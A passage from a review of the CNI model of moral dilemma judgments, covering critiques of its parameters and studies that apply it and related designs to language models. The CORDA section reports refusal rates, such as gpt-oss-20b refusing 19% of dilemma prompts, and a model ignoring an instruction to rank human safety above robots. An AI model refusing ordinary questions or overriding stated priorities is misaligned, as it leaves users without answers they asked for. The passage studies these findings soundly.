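Baron and Goodwin (2021), in a response also titled *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, consider this test too weak. N will be positive if most people read the dilemmas as intended, but a minority who read them differently can still create a false difference between groups. In one of their numerical examples, one group acts in 50%, 10%, 90% and 50% of the four versions, p1 to p4. A second group finds the prescribing norms less convincing and acts in 50%, 10%, 70% and 30%. As in the earlier example of unequal norms,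 the model fits perfectly but misattributes the difference, with N falling from 0.67 to 0.33 and I rising from 0.50 to 0.75. Baron adds that he once tried to classify the dilemmas from their text alone and gave up after a few.

### Variation between dilemmas

In response to the criticism, Gawronski and colleagues examined each of the six original scenarios across the eight 2017 experiments. In the abduction dilemma, where a president decides whether to let a ransom be paid for a journalist, the norm manipulation had no significant effect in six experiments and the opposite of the intended effect in two. Leaving this scenario out changed whether the result was statistically significant in one of 24 group comparisons.

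They conclude that every scenario captured the manipulation of consequences well, but in the transplant dilemma, consequences had no significant effect in four of the eight experiments. Norms had a very large effect there, with people acting in 13–27% of cases when a norm forbade the action and in 63–82% when a norm prescribed it. In the torture dilemma, consequences had large effects, and norms had smaller, less regular ones. C and N therefore depend on the mix of scenarios, and a different mix could make the same people look more or less sensitive to norms.

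### The order of the tree

In their first critique, Baron and Goodwin reported that putting norms before consequences in the tree could reverse a finding about gender. Gawronski and colleagues pointed out that this analysis had used process dissociation, not the CNI model. Their own comparison of the two orders, described earlier, used the CNI model and found no reversals. Baron and Goodwin accepted the correction but replied that the model does not guarantee that the two orders will agree in other data sets.

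In the second experiment by Ng and colleagues, thinking about reasons raised both N and C, but which parameter rose more depended on whether consequences or norms came first. With consequences first, N rose by 0.06 and C by 0.03, which looks mainly like an effect on norms. With norms first, the published averages give a rise from 0.39 to 0.42 for N and from 0.48 to 0.56 for C, which looks mainly like an effect on consequences. In the other two experiments, N changed more under either order.

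### Answers that go against both norms and consequences

Baron and Goodwin's most important objection is that the model depends on "perverse" answers to the congruent dilemmas, meaning answers that go against both the norm and the consequences.

The formula for I given earlier uses only perverse answers, and the model's equations show why. Such an answer can come only from the last branch of the tree, which a respondent reaches with probability q = (1 − C)(1 − N):

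- 1 − p3 = qI
- p2 = q(1 − I)

Adding the two equations gives (1 − p3) + p2 = q. Dividing the first equation by this sum removes q:

I = (1 − p3) / ((1 − p3) + p2)

If the model does not fit exactly, the incongruent dilemmas also have some influence on the estimate.

If the dilemmas are so clear that nobody gives a perverse answer, q is zero and I is undefined. Because q = (1 − C)(1 − N), either C or N must equal 1. If consequences come first in the model, C is the rate of action in trolley-like dilemmas, and N is 1 for everyone whose C is below 1. If norms come first, N varies and C is fixed at 1. Any difference between groups would therefore appear in whichever parameter came first.

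Baron and Goodwin tested this case with two public health scenarios. In one, a health provider plans to offer all its members a screening test that will save 1,000 lives. A new test would save 1,100 but is available for only half the members, chosen at random. The norm of equal treatment favours the old test, even though the new one would save more lives. By changing which option was already planned and which saved more lives, they could create all four versions without changing the norm.

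The 118 participants gave perverse answers to 14 of the 472 congruent questions (3%). Eight of the 14 were failures to act, so the formula gives I = 0.57 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.3 to 0.8). But the participants did differ in their preference for action. In the incongruent dilemmas, a person's tendency to choose the new option in one scenario correlated at 0.31 with the same tendency in the other. In the congruent dilemmas the correlation was only 0.07, although so few perverse answers left little variation to correlate.

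The result suggests that a preference for inaction may matter mainly when people feel torn. When the norm forbids acting, a person with such a preference might act in 30% of dilemmas if the benefits outweigh the costs and in none if they don't. When the norm prescribes acting, the rates might be 100% and 30%. The preference is obvious from the incongruent dilemmas, where the norm and the consequences conflict and the person acts only 30% of the time. But the CNI model cannot fit these rates, because it requires consequences to shift them equally under both norms, and here the shifts are 30 and 70 points.

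Gawronski and colleagues deny that their model needs perverse answers. They compare I to the intercept in a regression and say the important quantities are the differences between versions. They add that many perverse answers would harm the model by pushing C and N toward zero. This is a good defence of C, which a researcher can estimate without perverse answers, but it does not justify I, and N is still fixed at 1 when there are no perverse answers.

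Differences in the number of perverse answers can also distort comparisons of C and N between groups. In another of Baron and Goodwin's examples, two groups answer the incongruent dilemmas identically, acting in 60% of p1 and 40% of p4. The first group gives perverse answers to 10% of each congruent type and the second to 20%. C is 0.50 in the first group and 0.40 in the second, while N is 0.60 and 0.33, so a difference that might come from carelessness looks mostly like a difference in concern for norms.

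Baron and Goodwin think something similar may explain the psychopathy findings. In Luke and Gawronski's data, people with higher psychopathy scores gave many more perverse answers, and those with the highest scores barely distinguished between the two types of congruent dilemma. Psychopathy predicted a more utilitarian pattern in the incongruent dilemmas, but the regression coefficient fell from 0.11 to −0.01 once the analysis controlled for perverse answers.

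### The CAN algorithm as an alternative

*Resolving the Limitations of the CNI Model in Moral Decision Making* (Feng and Liu, 2022) presents the CAN algorithm as a solution to several of these problems. The algorithm only averages and subtracts rates, so its scores do not depend on the order of a processing tree. It also allows C and N to be negative, for instance when someone acts more often if acting would do more harm than good. The CNI model does not allow negative values, so people who answer this way can raise the average of individual scores.

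The algorithm's A, the overall rate of action, is not equivalent to I. When the CNI model fits exactly, A = 0.5 + q(0.5 − I), where q is the share of answers that neither norms nor consequences decide. If q is small, A stays close to 0.5, however strong the general preference for action or inaction is in those answers.

Feng and Liu compared the CNI model with CAN on data from 634 Polish students who had read the dilemmas in Polish or in a foreign language. They excluded 120 students whose answers the CNI model fitted poorly or could not score. The average N was 0.31 under the CNI model and 0.20 under CAN, and they call the higher figure an overestimate. However, most of the gap comes from how the two methods define N. The CNI model divides by 1 − C, so with their average C of 0.25, a CAN score of 0.20 becomes 0.27.

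They also argue that the CNI model makes false positives more likely. Among the students they kept, reading in a foreign language significantly lowered N under the CNI model but not under CAN. But the effect on N was also significant under CAN when they included all 634 students and controlled for language proficiency and understanding, which weakens the case that the CNI result was a false positive.

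CAN also directly scores perverse answers, meaning those that go against both principles. Foreign-language readers failed to act in 35% of the dilemmas where both principles favoured acting, compared with 29% for native-language readers. They acted in 30% of the dilemmas where both opposed acting, compared with 26%. Feng and Liu suggest that poorer understanding may explain the difference, which would be an alternative to the view that a foreign language makes people care less about norms and consequences.

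The scores cannot decide between these explanations, because they express the same fact in two ways. Adding CAN's formulas for C and N gives

C + N = p3 − p2,

and p3 − p2 falls by exactly as much as the two rates of perverse answers rise in total. More perverse answers therefore always mean a lower combined sensitivity, whatever the cause. The same identity limits Baron and Goodwin's analysis of psychopathy. Holding the number of perverse answers constant also holds C + N constant, so the analysis can show only whether psychopathy shifts the balance between the two. To learn whether people misread a dilemma or did not care about it, researchers need separate evidence, such as questions about which option each participant thought was fairer or did more good.

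### What the dispute settles

Both sides now accept that differences in answers to trolley-like dilemmas could come from sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms or a preference for inaction. They also agree that testing norms that prescribe action as well as norms that forbid it helps to separate these causes. Baron and Goodwin accept that the CNI model fits the data fairly well. C and N have reasonable support for comparing groups of people, because they are stable over a month and group differences usually keep the same direction when the order of the model's processing tree changes. Their absolute sizes mean less because they depend on the scenarios and the order of the tree.

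The meaning of I remains much less certain. Baron and Goodwin propose measuring the preference for inaction with many dilemmas in which norms favour neither option and the outcomes are equal, and comparing moral with non-moral cases to test whether the preference is general. They knew of no such test when they wrote in 2021. They also question whether a tree is the right kind of model. A single factor settles each answer in the CNI tree, whereas in the drift-diffusion models they suggest instead, reasons for both options accumulate until one side is far enough ahead. A stronger norm and weaker consequences can then have the same effect on the choice. A good fit to the CNI model does not rule this out, and other data, such as response times, would be needed to choose between the two accounts.

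## Dilemma experiments on language models

The human studies consistently support at least one use of the CNI model, which is comparing groups of people on consequences and norms. Wu and Deng (2025), in *What Counts Underlying LLMs’ Moral Dilemma Judgments?*, fitted the same model to the open language models Qwen-1.5-14B, Llama3-8B and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They used the battery of twelve scenarios and 48 dilemmas. The prompt asked for a "yes" or "no" on whether the action was acceptable and a certainty rating from 1 to 7, with no explanation.

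Each model answered every dilemma ten times at temperature zero, which gave 480 answers per condition. The prompt described the decision as visible to nobody in the private condition and to two people in the observed condition. The table shows the share of "yes" answers and the estimates. As before, a norm forbids the action in p1 and p2 and prescribes it in p3 and p4. The benefits of the action outweigh its harms in p1 and p3.

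| Model and condition | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | C | N | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, private | 0 | 0 | 0.417 | 0.583 | 0 | 0.500 | 1 |
| Qwen, observed | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 | 1 |
| Llama, private | 0.092 | 0.083 | 0.750 | 0.583 | 0.052 | 0.607 | 0.820 |
| Llama, observed | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.667 | 0.583 | 0.021 | 0.552 | 0.831 |
| DeepSeek, private | 0.667 | 0.583 | 0.750 | 0.917 | 0 | 0.208 | 0.211 |
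| DeepSeek, observed | 0.750 | 0.583 | 0.917 | 0.833 | 0.111 | 0.226 | 0.108 |

Wu and Deng conclude that norms influence the answers of Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek, and that consequences have little effect. They also conclude that Qwen's and Llama's answers favor inaction, while DeepSeek's favor action.

### Forty-eight answers or 480

Of the 24 acceptance rates in the table, 23 are multiples of one twelfth, which would happen if a model gave the same answer all ten times it saw a dilemma. The exception, Llama's 0.092, is 11 out of 120, so a single repeat probably differed from the others.

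The published confidence intervals nevertheless treat all 480 answers as independent. With a tenth as many observations, an interval becomes about 3.2 times as wide (the square root of 10). DeepSeek's N in the private condition was 0.208, with a published interval of 0.131 to 0.286. The wider interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.45, which includes zero, so the data no longer show that norms influenced DeepSeek. Llama's N remains above zero, with a widened interval of roughly 0.36 to 0.85.

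In a separate error, Wu and Deng almost certainly swapped Qwen's confidence intervals for N and I. In the private condition, they give N as 0.500 with an interval of 0.871 to 1.13, and I as 1 with an interval of 0.429 to 0.571. Neither interval contains its own estimate, but each contains the other estimate. The observed condition has the same problem, and elsewhere in the paper the same estimates of 0.333 and 1 appear with the intervals the other way round. Even with the intervals switched back, the one for I extends above 1, which is impossible for a probability. The usual approximation for confidence intervals is unreliable when an estimate is at the edge of its range.

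Whether the CNI model fits also depends on the number of independent answers. Wu and Deng do not report an overall test of fit, but G² can be calculated from their rates. If all 480 answers are independent, G² in the private condition is about 6.7 for Qwen, 5.0 for Llama and 14.3 for DeepSeek. All three exceed the usual threshold of 3.84, so the model is rejected. If only 48 are independent, the values are 0.7, 0.5 and 1.4, well below the threshold, and the model is not rejected. Therefore, either the published intervals are too narrow or the model used to produce the estimates does not fit the data.

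The CNI model fits DeepSeek poorly because it requires consequences to have the same effect under both kinds of norm. In the private condition, better consequences raised DeepSeek's acceptance of the action by 0.084 when the norm forbade the action and lowered acceptance by 0.167 when the norm prescribed it. The CNI model does not allow a negative C, so the best estimate is exactly 0, even though consequences had opposite effects under the two kinds of norm. Both effects are small, since a difference of 0.083 is one scenario out of twelve and 0.167 is two.

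Rewording the sentence about observers changed DeepSeek's consequence effects to 0.167 and 0.084 and raised C to 0.111, although no version's total changed by more than two scenarios. The published interval for this C excludes zero, but the corrected interval, about −0.11 to 0.33, includes it.

Another of the paper's statistically significant results rests on an even smaller change. Wu and Deng also had two copies of a model decide either in parallel or together, repeating the decision until they agreed. They report that collaboration lowered Qwen's preference for inaction from 1 to 0.947. Qwen accepted no forbidden actions in the parallel condition, but when the copies collaborated, it accepted one in twelve of those whose costs exceeded their benefits. Accepting the action in a single dilemma all ten times it was posed would produce that rate.

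### Preference for inaction or unequal norms

The contrast between the models' I values looks large enough to remain after these corrections. But estimating I assumes that a model follows forbidding and prescribing norms equally often, and language models trained to avoid causing harm might well violate this assumption. To show how much the assumption matters, the table compares the private condition, averaging the two versions for each norm, with hypothetical respondents. These respondents ignore consequences, have no general preference (I = 0.5) and follow the two kinds of norm at different rates.

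| Model | Forbidding norms followed | Prescribing norms followed | Predicted acceptance, forbidden and prescribed | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 and 0.50 | 0.00 and 0.50 |
| Llama | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.09 and 0.67 | 0.09 and 0.67 |
| DeepSeek | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 and 0.83 | 0.63 and 0.83 |

Qwen and Llama match the predictions exactly. DeepSeek accepted 15 of the 24 forbidden actions instead of the predicted 12, a difference that would arise by chance about 15% of the time. So the data do not show whether Qwen and Llama are reluctant to act or just give prohibitions more weight than duties to help. Qwen's answers in the observed condition are at best weak evidence of reluctance, because there were so few dilemmas. It accepted only 8 of 24 prescribed actions, while a respondent with no general preference for or against acting would accept about half even if it ignored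 the norm.

The answer format may also have affected the results, because "yes" always meant accepting the action. A bias toward answering "yes" or "no" would therefore look like a preference for action or inaction.

Some answers may also reflect misreading. In the private condition, DeepSeek went against both the norm and the consequences in 10 of 24 congruent dilemmas, Qwen in 7 and Llama in 4. Polish students reading in their own language gave such answers about 27% of the time, so Qwen's rate is close to theirs and DeepSeek's is high. The abduction scenario may cause some of the confusion, because the question in two versions is whether it is acceptable to veto a ransom payment and in the other two whether it is acceptable to approve one. The norm manipulation failed with people in this scenario, which makes up a twelfth of the dilemmas behind every rate in the first table. Wu and Deng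 also do not say which size of DeepSeek-R1 they ran. DeepSeek released much smaller models under the same name, trained on the full model's outputs, and a small model is more likely to misread a dilemma.

The best-supported result is that Qwen and Llama distinguished sharply between forbidden and prescribed actions. More scenarios, and answers sampled at a higher temperature, are needed to support claims about the models' preference for inaction and the effect of observers.

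### Groups of models

People are more likely to accept sacrificing one person to save several when they deliberate in groups than when they decide alone. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, looked for the same shift in GPT-4.1 and five open models: Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, QwQ, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Each model rated an action's acceptability from 1 to 7, either on its own or privately after six rounds of discussion with one or two copies of itself.

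The models gave higher ratings in groups when the dilemma involved direct personal harm, such as pushing someone off a bridge. Group discussion raised the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 80% (regression coefficient 0.594). All six models shifted this way, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Ratings for impersonal harm, such as flipping a switch, did not change significantly.

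A published transcript shows the shift. A wartime doctor will kill both of a parent's children in experiments unless the parent hands over one. The first agent rates handing over a child at 2. In each later turn, an agent praises the previous turn, adds a consideration such as duress or "moral resilience", and raises the score or leaves it unchanged. After the discussion, one agent privately gives a 7 and the other a 6. The benefit of saving one child was already mentioned in the first turn, when the score was 2, and the later turns add little about outcomes. In this example, accumulating agreement and greater concern for consequences explain the rise equally well.

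To find the cause, Keshmirian and colleagues used several sets of items, including the CNI dilemmas. They used regression to compare solo and group ratings within each of the four versions of these dilemmas. They report no estimates of C, N or I in their results or appendices.

With the six models pooled, ratings changed significantly in only one version of the dilemmas, rising for actions that both the norm and the consequences favour (p3). The results section interprets this as greater sensitivity to consequences, with no change in sensitivity to norms or preference for inaction, and says it matches the human pattern. The abstract instead says that groups of models differ from human groups because they show "either reduced norm sensitivity or enhanced impartiality".

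A change in p3 alone supports neither account. In the CNI equations, p3 rises if C or N rises or if I falls, and responses to the other three versions are needed to distinguish these causes.

| Change in one parameter | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C rises | Up | Down | Up | Down |
| N rises | Down | Down | Up | Up |
| I falls | Up | Up | Up | Up |

No row has a change in p3 alone. The other versions may have changed by amounts too small to detect, and equations for yes-or-no choices may not apply to ratings on a seven-point scale. But the published analysis gives no reason to choose C over the alternatives.

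The results for individual models are harder to interpret because the signs are inconsistent. Keshmirian and colleagues describe both positive coefficients (0.328 for the pooled data and 0.427 for GPT-4.1) and negative ones (−0.363 for QwQ and −0.868 for Llama 3.3) as shifts toward utilitarian judgment. They also define p3 as the version in which acting produces the best outcome, but treat it as the one with the worst outcome when discussing Llama. Their claim about impartiality, from a questionnaire on utilitarian attitudes, has a similar problem. They report a pooled increase, but five of the six models have negative coefficients.

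A separate set of dilemmas contrasted harmful actions with harmful omissions. Group discussion made Qwen3 more accepting of harmful actions, Qwen2.5 less accepting of them, and GPT-4.1 less accepting of harmful omissions. A general loss of reluctance to act would not explain these differences. The shift more likely has different causes in different models.

The human evidence comes from stronger methods. According to Keshmirian and colleagues, Rokosz, Białek, Stefańczyk and Gawronski (2025) used the CNI model to test all three explanations in people and attributed the group effect entirely to greater sensitivity to consequences. It will remain unclear whether groups of language models resemble people in this respect until someone fits the CNI model to their answers.

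### Adding a reason to break the rule

The CNI battery reverses the balance of harms and benefits. A simpler approach is to add a consideration that favours one side of a dilemma. Sauter and Schirmer (2026) did this in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, using 302 dilemmas in which exactly one of two actions breaks a moral rule, such as "do not kill" or "do not break the law".

In one dilemma, a gang is holding hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The consequentialist variation adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. The emotional variation adds the hostages' screams and pleas for help, and the relational variation makes the hostages members of the respondent's family. Sauter and Schirmer measured how much each variation changed the probability of choosing the rule-breaking action.

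They tested 22 models at temperature 1, collecting 60 answers per dilemma across three question formats and both orders of the options. In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 usually followed the rule. Nearly all became more likely to break it when the context changed, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. The consequentialist variation had the largest average effect, followed by the emotional and relational ones.

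Models that rarely broke rules shifted about as far after a change of context as models that often did. When Sauter and Schirmer plotted each model's average after the change against its original average, the slope was close to 1. Measuring a model's overall rate of rule-breaking therefore gives little information about how it responds to new considerations.

The consequentialist shift resembles the CNI model's p1 − p2 because it compares two versions in which the norm opposes the same action. But it isn't a pure measure of sensitivity to consequences. Sauter and Schirmer intended the added clause to state benefits that were already implicit, yet preventing "further crimes by the gang" is arguably a new benefit, so the shift combines the effects of new consequences and greater emphasis on old ones. The emotional variation, which doesn't change what happens to anyone, had a similar though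 smaller effect. So part of the consequentialist shift may be a response to any text that makes breaking the rule more sympathetic. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test morally irrelevant changes, which would have shown how much the answers change when the added text gives no reason to change them.

They also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. People responded most to the relational variation (12.2 points), then the emotional (10.5) and the consequentialist (8.3), while most models responded most to the consequentialist variation. A model could agree with people on the original dilemmas without responding to the same changes. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B matched the human majority category in only 35% of dilemmas, but its shifts under the consequentialist variation had a correlation of 0.52 with people's shifts. GPT-4o-mini matched the majority in 65%, with a correlation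 of 0.40. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation must reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant, so the ranking of individual models is uncertain.

Sauter and Schirmer used steering to change the shift in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They recorded the model's activations at the end of each original dilemma and its variation, and subtracted the original's activations from the variation's. They then averaged the differences, giving more weight to dilemmas where the variation had made rule-breaking more likely, and added multiples of the resulting vector while the model answered 32 new dilemmas. Positive multiples increased the shift, while negative multiples reduced and then reversed it, so that the added context made the model less likely to break the rule. Steering lowered scores on tests of general ability by 1 to 3 percentage points.

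This shows that something in the activations affects how context changes the answer, but it is less clear what the vector represents. The weighting favours dilemmas where the model moved toward breaking the rule, so the vector may partly represent a tendency to choose the rule-breaking option, whatever the reason. By the standard of selective influence, a vector for sensitivity to consequences should change responses to outcomes but not responses to norms or the general willingness to act.

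### Keeping the outcome and changing the act

In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with between 4 and 26 billion parameters on a benchmark of 90 dilemmas about trolleys, medicine, scarce resources, animals, robots and conflicts between people. Some dilemmas change how the harm happens while keeping the outcome constant.

All ten models chose to pull a lever that sacrificed one person to save five in more than 90% of runs. When saving the five required pushing someone off a bridge, nine of the ten chose not to act in more than half of runs, even when the prompt explicitly ranked minimising human harm first. The models followed that instruction far less often when the action was throwing someone out of a lifeboat or harvesting a healthy patient's organs.

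This is good evidence against a general reluctance to act, which would also have stopped the models from pulling the lever. Something about the act itself makes the difference. It could be a norm against direct harm, or an aversion to producing text that resembles the harmful content safety training discourages. Singh and colleagues favour the second explanation. They also acknowledge that the models may have seen standard answers to the lever and bridge cases in training.

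Their broader claim, that nine of the ten models are deontological by default, has weaker support. Each dilemma is scored against four ranked lists of norms, which they call morality chains. The utility chain asks only for less harm, with humans ranked above animals and animals above robots. The dual-process chain puts avoiding direct personal harm first for each kind of being and minimising total harm second. Higher norms count for more. The weight of each norm is

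(sum of the weights of all lower norms + 1) / β,

where the lowest norm has a weight of 1 and β is a setting of the metric. If β is 1, three norms have weights of 4, 2 and 1.

Without any instructions, nine models scored highest on the dual-process chain. But a respondent that never acts would look deontological on this measure. In a trolley case involving only humans, the dual-process chain has two relevant norms, with weights of 2 and 1 if β is 1. The respondent never causes direct harm, so it satisfies the heavier norm and earns at least two thirds of the maximum score. The utility chain has only the norm of minimising harm, and the respondent scores badly on it by letting five people die. Singh and colleagues warn that scores on different chains are not comparable, because some chains are easier to satisfy, yet the claim about defaults depends on comparing them.

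CORDA also counts every refusal or unreadable answer as the outcome of doing nothing. Singh and colleagues argue that a refusal has foreseeable consequences and should count as a choice. That is reasonable if the model controls what happens, but it makes refusal indistinguishable from a judgment in favour of inaction. This hardly matters for nine models, which refused less than 2.6% of prompts. But OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b refused 19.0% overall and 28.9% in the medical dilemmas, so a substantial part of its apparent inaction may not reflect a judgment.

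When the prompt specified a chain, every model's average score for following it rose slightly, by 0.013 to 0.050. In 14% to 27% of cases, a model chose the wrong option both with and without the instruction. Singh and colleagues call these cases uncorrectable and attribute many of them to safety training, but some look like reasoning errors. In one case, the prompt told Cohere's Command-R 7B to put human safety above robots, but the model chose to push a maintenance worker off a burning building to save four prototype robots, explaining that the robots could help in future rescues. Excessive aversion to direct harm doesn't explain this choice, because it would have led the model to spare the worker.

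### Why the designs seem to disagree

Sauter and Schirmer find that consequences affect nearly every model, while Wu and Deng find that they hardly matter. Their results are closer than these conclusions suggest, since Sauter and Schirmer's typical shift is 0.05 to 0.15 and Wu and Deng's values of C in the first table range from 0 to 0.11. Sauter and Schirmer measured the effect of consequences with 269 dilemmas, enough to detect a small effect. Wu and Deng used twelve scenarios, and their corrected interval for DeepSeek's C in the private condition extends about 0.25 on either side of zero, so an effect of 0.15 could easily have gone undetected.

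Temperature is another difference. With greedy decoding, an answer changes only if a different option becomes the most probable, so the measured effect can be much smaller or much larger than the change in probability. The table shows two invented cases for a single dilemma.

| Probability of acting when costs exceed benefits | When benefits exceed costs | Effect at temperature 1 | Effect with greedy decoding |
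|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 15 points | 0 points |
| 45% | 55% | 10 points | 100 points |

A model with firm default answers resembles the first row. Consequences may affect its responses in every dilemma and still appear to have no effect at temperature zero. To address this, Sauter and Schirmer report both the average shift and how often the preferred option changes. They also count the dilemmas that started close to 50%, where a small shift is enough to change the answer.

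The studies also summarise the answers differently. One measure is the shift, which is the difference in how often a model acts between two versions of a dilemma. A constant reluctance to act lowers the rate in both versions and mostly cancels out, leaving the effect of the added consideration. Another measure is the level, such as the share of runs in which a model refuses to push someone, which includes every influence on the answer. A model that acts in 10% of dilemmas normally and 22% when the benefits are larger is both strongly inclined against the action and sensitive to consequences. A study that measures shifts would emphasise the 12-point change, while one that measures levels would emphasise the 78% of cases in which the model still did nothing.

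The way missing answers are scored can widen the gap. When a model gave no valid answer to a dilemma in a particular question format, Sauter and Schirmer assigned each option a probability of 50%. A model that always refused would therefore show no preference in their study but a complete preference for inaction in CORDA. Most models in both studies refused too rarely for the scoring to change the averages, but it could determine the result for a model that often refuses.

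Dilemmas with the right structure help only if the analysis uses that structure. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) gave ChatGPT 4.0 and Claude Sonnet twelve scenarios and found that both alternated between utilitarian and deontological answers. Four of the scenarios closely follow the CNI design. In two of them, a hospital director can take his son off a ventilator to save five patients, either from death or from painful lung inflammation. In the other two, he can transfer his dying son but risks giving nurses an infection, either mild or possibly fatal. Comparing the answers to all four would help separate the effects of consequences, norms and a preference for inaction. Labelling each answer as utilitarian or deontological brings back the ambiguity that the four versions were meant to remove.

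All of these results will become outdated as new models are released. Wu and Deng's estimates describe two models from 2024 and one from January 2025. Sauter and Schirmer ran their tests in November 2025 on models as recent as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and CORDA covers only small and medium-sized models. There is also no single trend to extrapolate. In Sauter and Schirmer's data, newer open models were more sensitive to context than their predecessors, while newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic were less sensitive.

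## Omission bias and the tendency to answer no

In Wu and Deng's experiment, "yes" always meant acting, so their estimates cannot distinguish a model that avoids action from one that favours the word "no". Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested people and language models for both tendencies in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They asked GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct either to emulate a person's decision or to give advice on it.

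### A stronger preference for inaction than people show

In the first of their four studies, they gave 22 dilemmas to the models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, counts 13 moral dilemmas, which set costs and benefits against a moral rule, and nine collective action problems, which set self-interest against the common good. The moral dilemmas included whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and the collective action problems included whether to save water during a drought.

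Dolan reports that the models endorsed inaction in the moral dilemmas more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. Obeying prohibitions would not explain why the models avoided actions that break none, so this is evidence of a preference for inaction itself.

In the collective problems, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required acting, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. The models also chose it about half the time when it required acting, but 99.25% of the time when it required doing nothing. Averaged across these two groups of problems, the models chose inaction about 75% of the time. There were only nine problems, so differences in subject matter could explain part of the gap.

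### Rewording the question

Study 2, with 474 participants (490 in the preprint), tested whether the wording of the question affected the answers. 404 Media illustrates the method with a person who is on an important call when a roommate needs help. One version asks whether the person leaves the meeting to help, and the other asks whether the person stays in the meeting rather than help. The options are the same, but "no" means staying in the first version and leaving in the second, so a respondent that answers "no" to both contradicts itself.

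The table below shows how this separates the two tendencies in three invented models. Each percentage is an average over dilemmas, and inaction leads to the better outcome in about half of them.

| Invented model | Chooses inaction when "no" means inaction | Chooses inaction when "yes" means inaction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers inaction | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Prefers the word "no" | 70% | 30% | 50% |
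| Prefers both | 80% | 40% | 60% |

A study that used only the first wording would find the same preference for inaction in the first two models and the strongest preference in the third. Using both wordings equally often, called counterbalancing, corrects this. The average of the two columns measures the preference for inaction, and half the difference between them measures the pull toward "no". For the third model, the preference for inaction is 10 points above an even split, and the pull toward "no" is 20 points.

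In Study 2, Cheung and colleagues found the omission bias again and found that most models, unlike people, were biased toward answering "no". They replicated both biases in Study 3, which had 491 participants and used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. For these dilemmas, 404 Media reports an average yes–no bias of 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the four models. If these figures are differences between the two wordings, a study with only one wording could misstate a model's preference for inaction by up to 17 points.

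Not all models are biased toward "no". In the preprint, Cheung and colleagues named GPT-4o as an exception, and in Himmelreich's lever experiment, GPT-4o-mini was biased toward "yes".

### The contribution of fine-tuning

Study 4 compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. One was only pretrained, one was trained further (fine-tuned) as a chatbot, and the third, Centaur, was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes–no biases, while the other two did not.

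The pretrained version alone would be weak evidence, because a model that has not learned to follow instructions may answer almost at random, and random answers show no bias. Centaur is stronger evidence because it was fine-tuned to answer experimental questions and did not acquire the biases, so fine-tuning does not automatically produce them. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases "likely arise from fine-tuning models for chatbot applications". But the comparison covers only one model family and does not show which part of chatbot training is responsible. Training on refusals, on human ratings of answers or on examples of cautious advice could produce the biases.

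### Which CNI estimates a word bias could distort

A bias toward "no" affects all three CNI parameters, and the test of fit may not detect it. Suppose a model has C = 0.2, N = 0.5 and no preference between action and inaction (I = 0.5), but answers "no" automatically a quarter of the time. The table shows the effect of this bias if "yes" always means acting.

| | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | C | N | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
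| Without automatic "no" answers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| With automatic "no" answers | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.73 |

The constraint p1 − p2 = p3 − p4 still holds, so the CNI model fits perfectly. But its estimates are those of a respondent that is less sensitive to consequences and norms and prefers inaction.

Wu and Deng's values of I are the results most vulnerable to a yes–no bias. A bias toward "no" could have raised the estimates for Qwen (1) and Llama (0.82), and a bias toward "yes" could have lowered DeepSeek's (0.21). Either bias could also have hidden some of the models' sensitivity to consequences. Neither can explain why Qwen and Llama accepted prescribed actions much more often than forbidden ones, because a bias toward a word would apply to both. Keshmirian and colleagues avoided this problem by using a seven-point scale. The human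 studies are also less vulnerable, because the yes–no bias was small in people.

If a CNI question is reworded from "Is it acceptable to pull the lever?" to "Is it acceptable not to pull it?", a respondent can answer "yes" to both versions without contradiction, because both options may be permissible. Asking what the respondent would do avoids this problem, since nobody can both pull the lever and leave it alone.

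### Word, position and meaning

A model may tend to answer "no" because it favours the word itself, its position in the list of options, or rejecting whatever the question proposes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* separates these causes in ten recent models, using 20 dilemmas, some from Cheung and colleagues. The experiment asked whether the model approved of a course of action or opposed it, and varied whether "yes" or "no" came first. A further experiment replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

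Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning turned off, had the largest bias. When "yes" was listed first, the model was 91 percentage points less likely to choose an option if choosing it meant answering "yes" than if it meant answering "no". A preference for the word "no" accounted for 70 of these points, and a preference for the last answer listed accounted for the other 21. Turning on reasoning reduced the total by about 70 points. The size of the effect depends on treating "approve" and "oppose" as opposites, although someone with no opinion could honestly answer "no" to both questions.

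At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6-Luna appeared almost unbiased in the yes–no test, with an 8-point difference that could be due to chance. But with neutral labels, it had a 42-point preference for affirming what the question proposed. A bias toward the word "no" may have hidden this preference in the yes–no test, although the two figures come from different answer formats. A model with a small yes–no bias may therefore still be affected by the form of the question.

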